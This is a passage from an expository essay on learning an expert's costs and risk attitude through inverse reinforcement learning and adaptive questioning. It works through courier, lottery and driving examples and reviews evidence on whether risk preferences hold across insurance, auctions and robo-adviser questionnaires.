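*Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* does try to learn both, for an expert who uses a spectral risk measure. Since some environment separates any two candidates that meet its conditions, Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal propose the following procedure:

1. List a finite number of candidates, each a pair of a cost function and a risk measure, and give them equal weight.
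2. Present an environment and record the expert's action.
3. Calculate the regret of this action under each candidate, which is the amount by which its risk exceeds the lowest risk available.
4. Multiply each candidate's weight by $e^{-k\,\times\,\text{regret}}$, where $k$ is a learning rate, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
5. Choose the environment that best separates the leading candidates, and return to step 2.

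An environment's distinguishing power measures how well it separates two candidates. It is the product of two regrets, which are calculated by taking the best action for each candidate and finding its regret under the other. The product is zero if the candidates agree on the best action, and large only if each candidate's best action is a serious mistake under the other.

Two candidates could describe the sender who chooses between couriers. Candidate X has a penalty of 0.4 for a late parcel and uses CVaR at level 0.2, while candidate Y has a penalty of 0.08 and is risk-neutral. The numbers in brackets are the regrets for choosing the other courier.

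| Courier one: chance of late delivery | Courier two: chance of loss | X chooses | Y chooses | Distinguishing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | one (0.10) | one (0.02) | 0 |
| 10% | 2% | two (0.10) | one (0.012) | 0.0012 |
| 20% | 5% | two (0.15) | one (0.034) | 0.0051 |

The last question is close to the best possible with these two couriers. If the sender chooses courier two and $k=4$, as in most of the simulations, Y's weight relative to X falls by only 13%. Raising X's weight from 50% to 95% would take 22 such answers. If the sender never errs, one answer is enough to rule Y out. Cheng and colleagues suggest that gradual down-weighting could protect against the expert's mistakes, but their simulated experts made none.

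The simulations of one-off choices had three outcomes, two actions and 36 candidates. In each of 25 runs, the learner could choose from 500 environments. When it picked environments at random, the weight on the true candidate approached 1, as Cheng and colleagues prove it must, but this took up to 5,000 rounds. The learner was much faster when it chose environments by their distinguishing power, whether it compared only the two leading candidates or averaged over pairs drawn according to their weights. Learning was slower in a second set of simulations, where the expert acted indefinitely and the learner also had to find the discount factor. Averaging over pairs gave more consistent results in that set.

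These simulations hardly test whether the method can separate cost from risk attitude. In the first set, all three candidate cost functions used the costs 0, 0.5 and 1, and differed only in which outcome had which cost. Two choices between certain outcomes would be enough to identify the right candidate. The middle cost was always halfway between the other two, so the candidates did not differ in the way that can be mistaken for caution.

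The procedure also does not detect when the expert's true risk measure is missing from the list of candidates. In one test, the learner knew the costs, the expert's CVaR level was 0.24, and the listed levels ran from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.04, which omits 0.24. The learner converged on the closest candidate when the questions were well chosen, but did not converge when they were random. It would presumably converge on some spectral risk measure even for an expert with a curved utility function.

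Cheng and colleagues have robo-advisers in mind. These automated services recommend investments and cannot ask a client hundreds of questions. Raising $k$ makes the weights converge sooner but increases the chance of settling on the wrong candidate. Offering more options per question could also reduce the number of questions needed. If the costs are known, a single question with $L$ options and $2L+1$ outcomes can separate $L$ candidates. Whether one question can do this when the costs are unknown is still open. In their December 2025 revision, Cheng and colleagues study questionnaires of two-option choices and prove how fast the method learns from a finite number of answers.

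Psychologists and economists use similar methods to choose between whole theories. *Optimal Decision Stimuli for Risky Choice Experiments* chooses each question based on earlier answers, because some questions separate models better than others. *Bayesian Rapid Optimal Adaptive Design (BROAD)* (2020) groups each theory with the noisy answers it could produce, and applies the method to six theories of risky choice. An observer could first use such a method to check that the candidate models include the right kind.

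In many settings the observer cannot set the probabilities freely. Cheng and colleagues mention driving, where cars must obey physical laws. Chen and colleagues' active-learning method for the driving model lets the learner choose situations for further demonstrations. In the earlier example with the gap, a good choice would be the situation that reveals the lower end of the driver's range for the probability of braking.

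### Trade-offs first, then lotteries

An expert may have both a curved utility function and distorted probability weights. The results so far suggest an order in which to ask such an expert questions. Take the earlier expert who finds outcome B as good as a 63.2% chance of outcome A, which has a reward of 100, and suppose that each day brings A, B or nothing. At least three explanations fit:

- **Risk-neutral:** B has a reward of 63.2.
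- **Curved utility:** B has a reward of 40, and the expert's utility is the square root of the total reward.
- **Distorted weights:** B has a reward of 40 and utility is linear, but the expert gives a chance $p$ of the better outcome a weight of $p^2$.

The last two explanations agree on every choice between lotteries that each offer one prize or nothing, but the following questions separate them.

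| Question | Risk-neutral | Curved utility | Distorted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A once or B twice, for certain? | B twice | A once | A once |
| How many A's, at even odds against nothing, are as good as one A for certain? | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| How many are as good as an even chance of the previous answer or one A? | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| The same again, with the new answer | 4 | 16 | 10 |

The first question involves no chance, so neither the utility function nor the weights can affect the answer. With more days, the observer can determine B's reward more precisely, as in the earlier example of exact ties. Under either of the last two explanations, the expert is indifferent between five B's and two A's, so B's reward is 40.

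This step assumes that rewards add up, which the observer can check. If the expert prefers A and then nothing to B on both days, adding A on a third day to both options should not change that preference. An expert who takes the square root of each day's reward separately would choose B on both days, with or without the third day, and so pass the check. The observer would then treat the square root's curvature as part of the reward.

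The remaining questions use the trade-off method. A single coin toss before the first day decides the whole plan, so the expert can't react to rewards along the way. The odds are always even, so each answer is higher than the last by the same amount of utility, however the expert weights the odds. If the answers are 4, 9 and 16, utility grows as the square root of the total. If they are 4, 7 and 10, utility is linear in the total.

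Once the observer knows $U$, changing the probabilities reveals the weights. If the chance of winning falls to one third, both cautious experts need a possible prize of nine A's to give up a certain one. This implies a weight of one third, equal to the probability, if the utility is a square root, and a weight of one ninth if it is linear.

Telling the expert the odds reduces the risk of confusing caution with a mistaken belief, and offering only gains keeps loss aversion out of the comparison. Noise is harder to deal with because answers of 7 and 9 are close enough for an inconsistent expert to give either. The observer would have to repeat the question or continue to the next one, where the answers are 10 and 16. The set of gambles also matters when the observer estimates risk attitude and consistency together. *Empirical underidentification in estimating random utility models* (Olschewski,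 Sirotkin and Rieskamp, 2022) examines this issue.

To test the driver who stays six car lengths back, an observer would first have the driver follow a car that holds a steady, announced speed. The observer would measure the driver's dislike of closeness itself by offering trade-offs between closeness and something else the driver values, such as time. The observer would then have the lead car brake with a stated probability, and finally change that probability.

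### Does one risk attitude hold across settings?

Combining environments this way helps only if the expert has the same risk attitude in all of them. If the expert had a different utility function in each environment, each new policy would add an unknown.

Evidence from insurance suggests that risk attitudes are only partly stable across contexts. *Are Risk Preferences Stable across Contexts?* (Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum, 2011) compared the deductibles that the same households chose for car and home insurance. It rejected the hypothesis of a single risk attitude, and many households appeared more risk-averse about their homes than about their cars. *How General Are Risk Preferences?* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2012) studied employees' choices of five kinds of insurance and one retirement investment. It found a common element in all the insurance choices but a considerably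 weaker link between insurance and investment. At most about 30% of employees made choices that could be consistent across all six.

Some of this instability may come from the models. The study of car and home insurance assumed expected utility, but Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues later found that households overweight the probability of a claim by a larger factor when claims are rarer. An analyst who attributed this overweighting entirely to the curvature of the utility function would conclude that the same household is more risk-averse where claims are rarer.

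Unmeasured rewards can also make a stable attitude look unstable. Crosetto (2025) describes an auction in which a player bids for an object worth 10 euros against a computer that bids a random amount between 0 and 10. The player pays their own bid if they win. A risk-neutral player should bid 5 euros and a risk-averse player should bid more, but Crosetto warns that many things besides risk aversion can affect bids. A bid of 6.67 euros fits a player with square-root utility, but it also fits a risk-neutral player who values winning itself at 3.33 euros. The risk-neutral player would seem risk-averse in the auction but not when buying insurance.

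The way an observer asks a question can also affect the answer. *A comparison of risk preference elicitation methods and presentation formats* found that, among pension fund participants in the construction sector, presentation format influenced measured risk preferences less than the elicitation method and individual characteristics did. But even small changes in format can have an effect. *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two trillion dollar Market* (2026) reports that the order of the answer options affected how about 3,000 experienced American investors answered questions about their preferences, goals and expectations, but not questions about age or gender. In a trial with 10,000 investors at a Chinese robo-adviser, the order also changed their risk scores and their investments. An observer who later compared those investments with the scores could mistake an effect of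 the questionnaire for confirmation that the scores were right.

An observer can test whether risk attitude is the same across environments by fitting the reward and risk attitude to all but one environment and predicting behaviour in the one left out. If the prediction fails and a better model of the reward does not fix it, the observer has to treat the environments separately and vary the probabilities within each one. For the driver, this would mean keeping the same car, road and leader and changing only the stated chance that the leader brakes.
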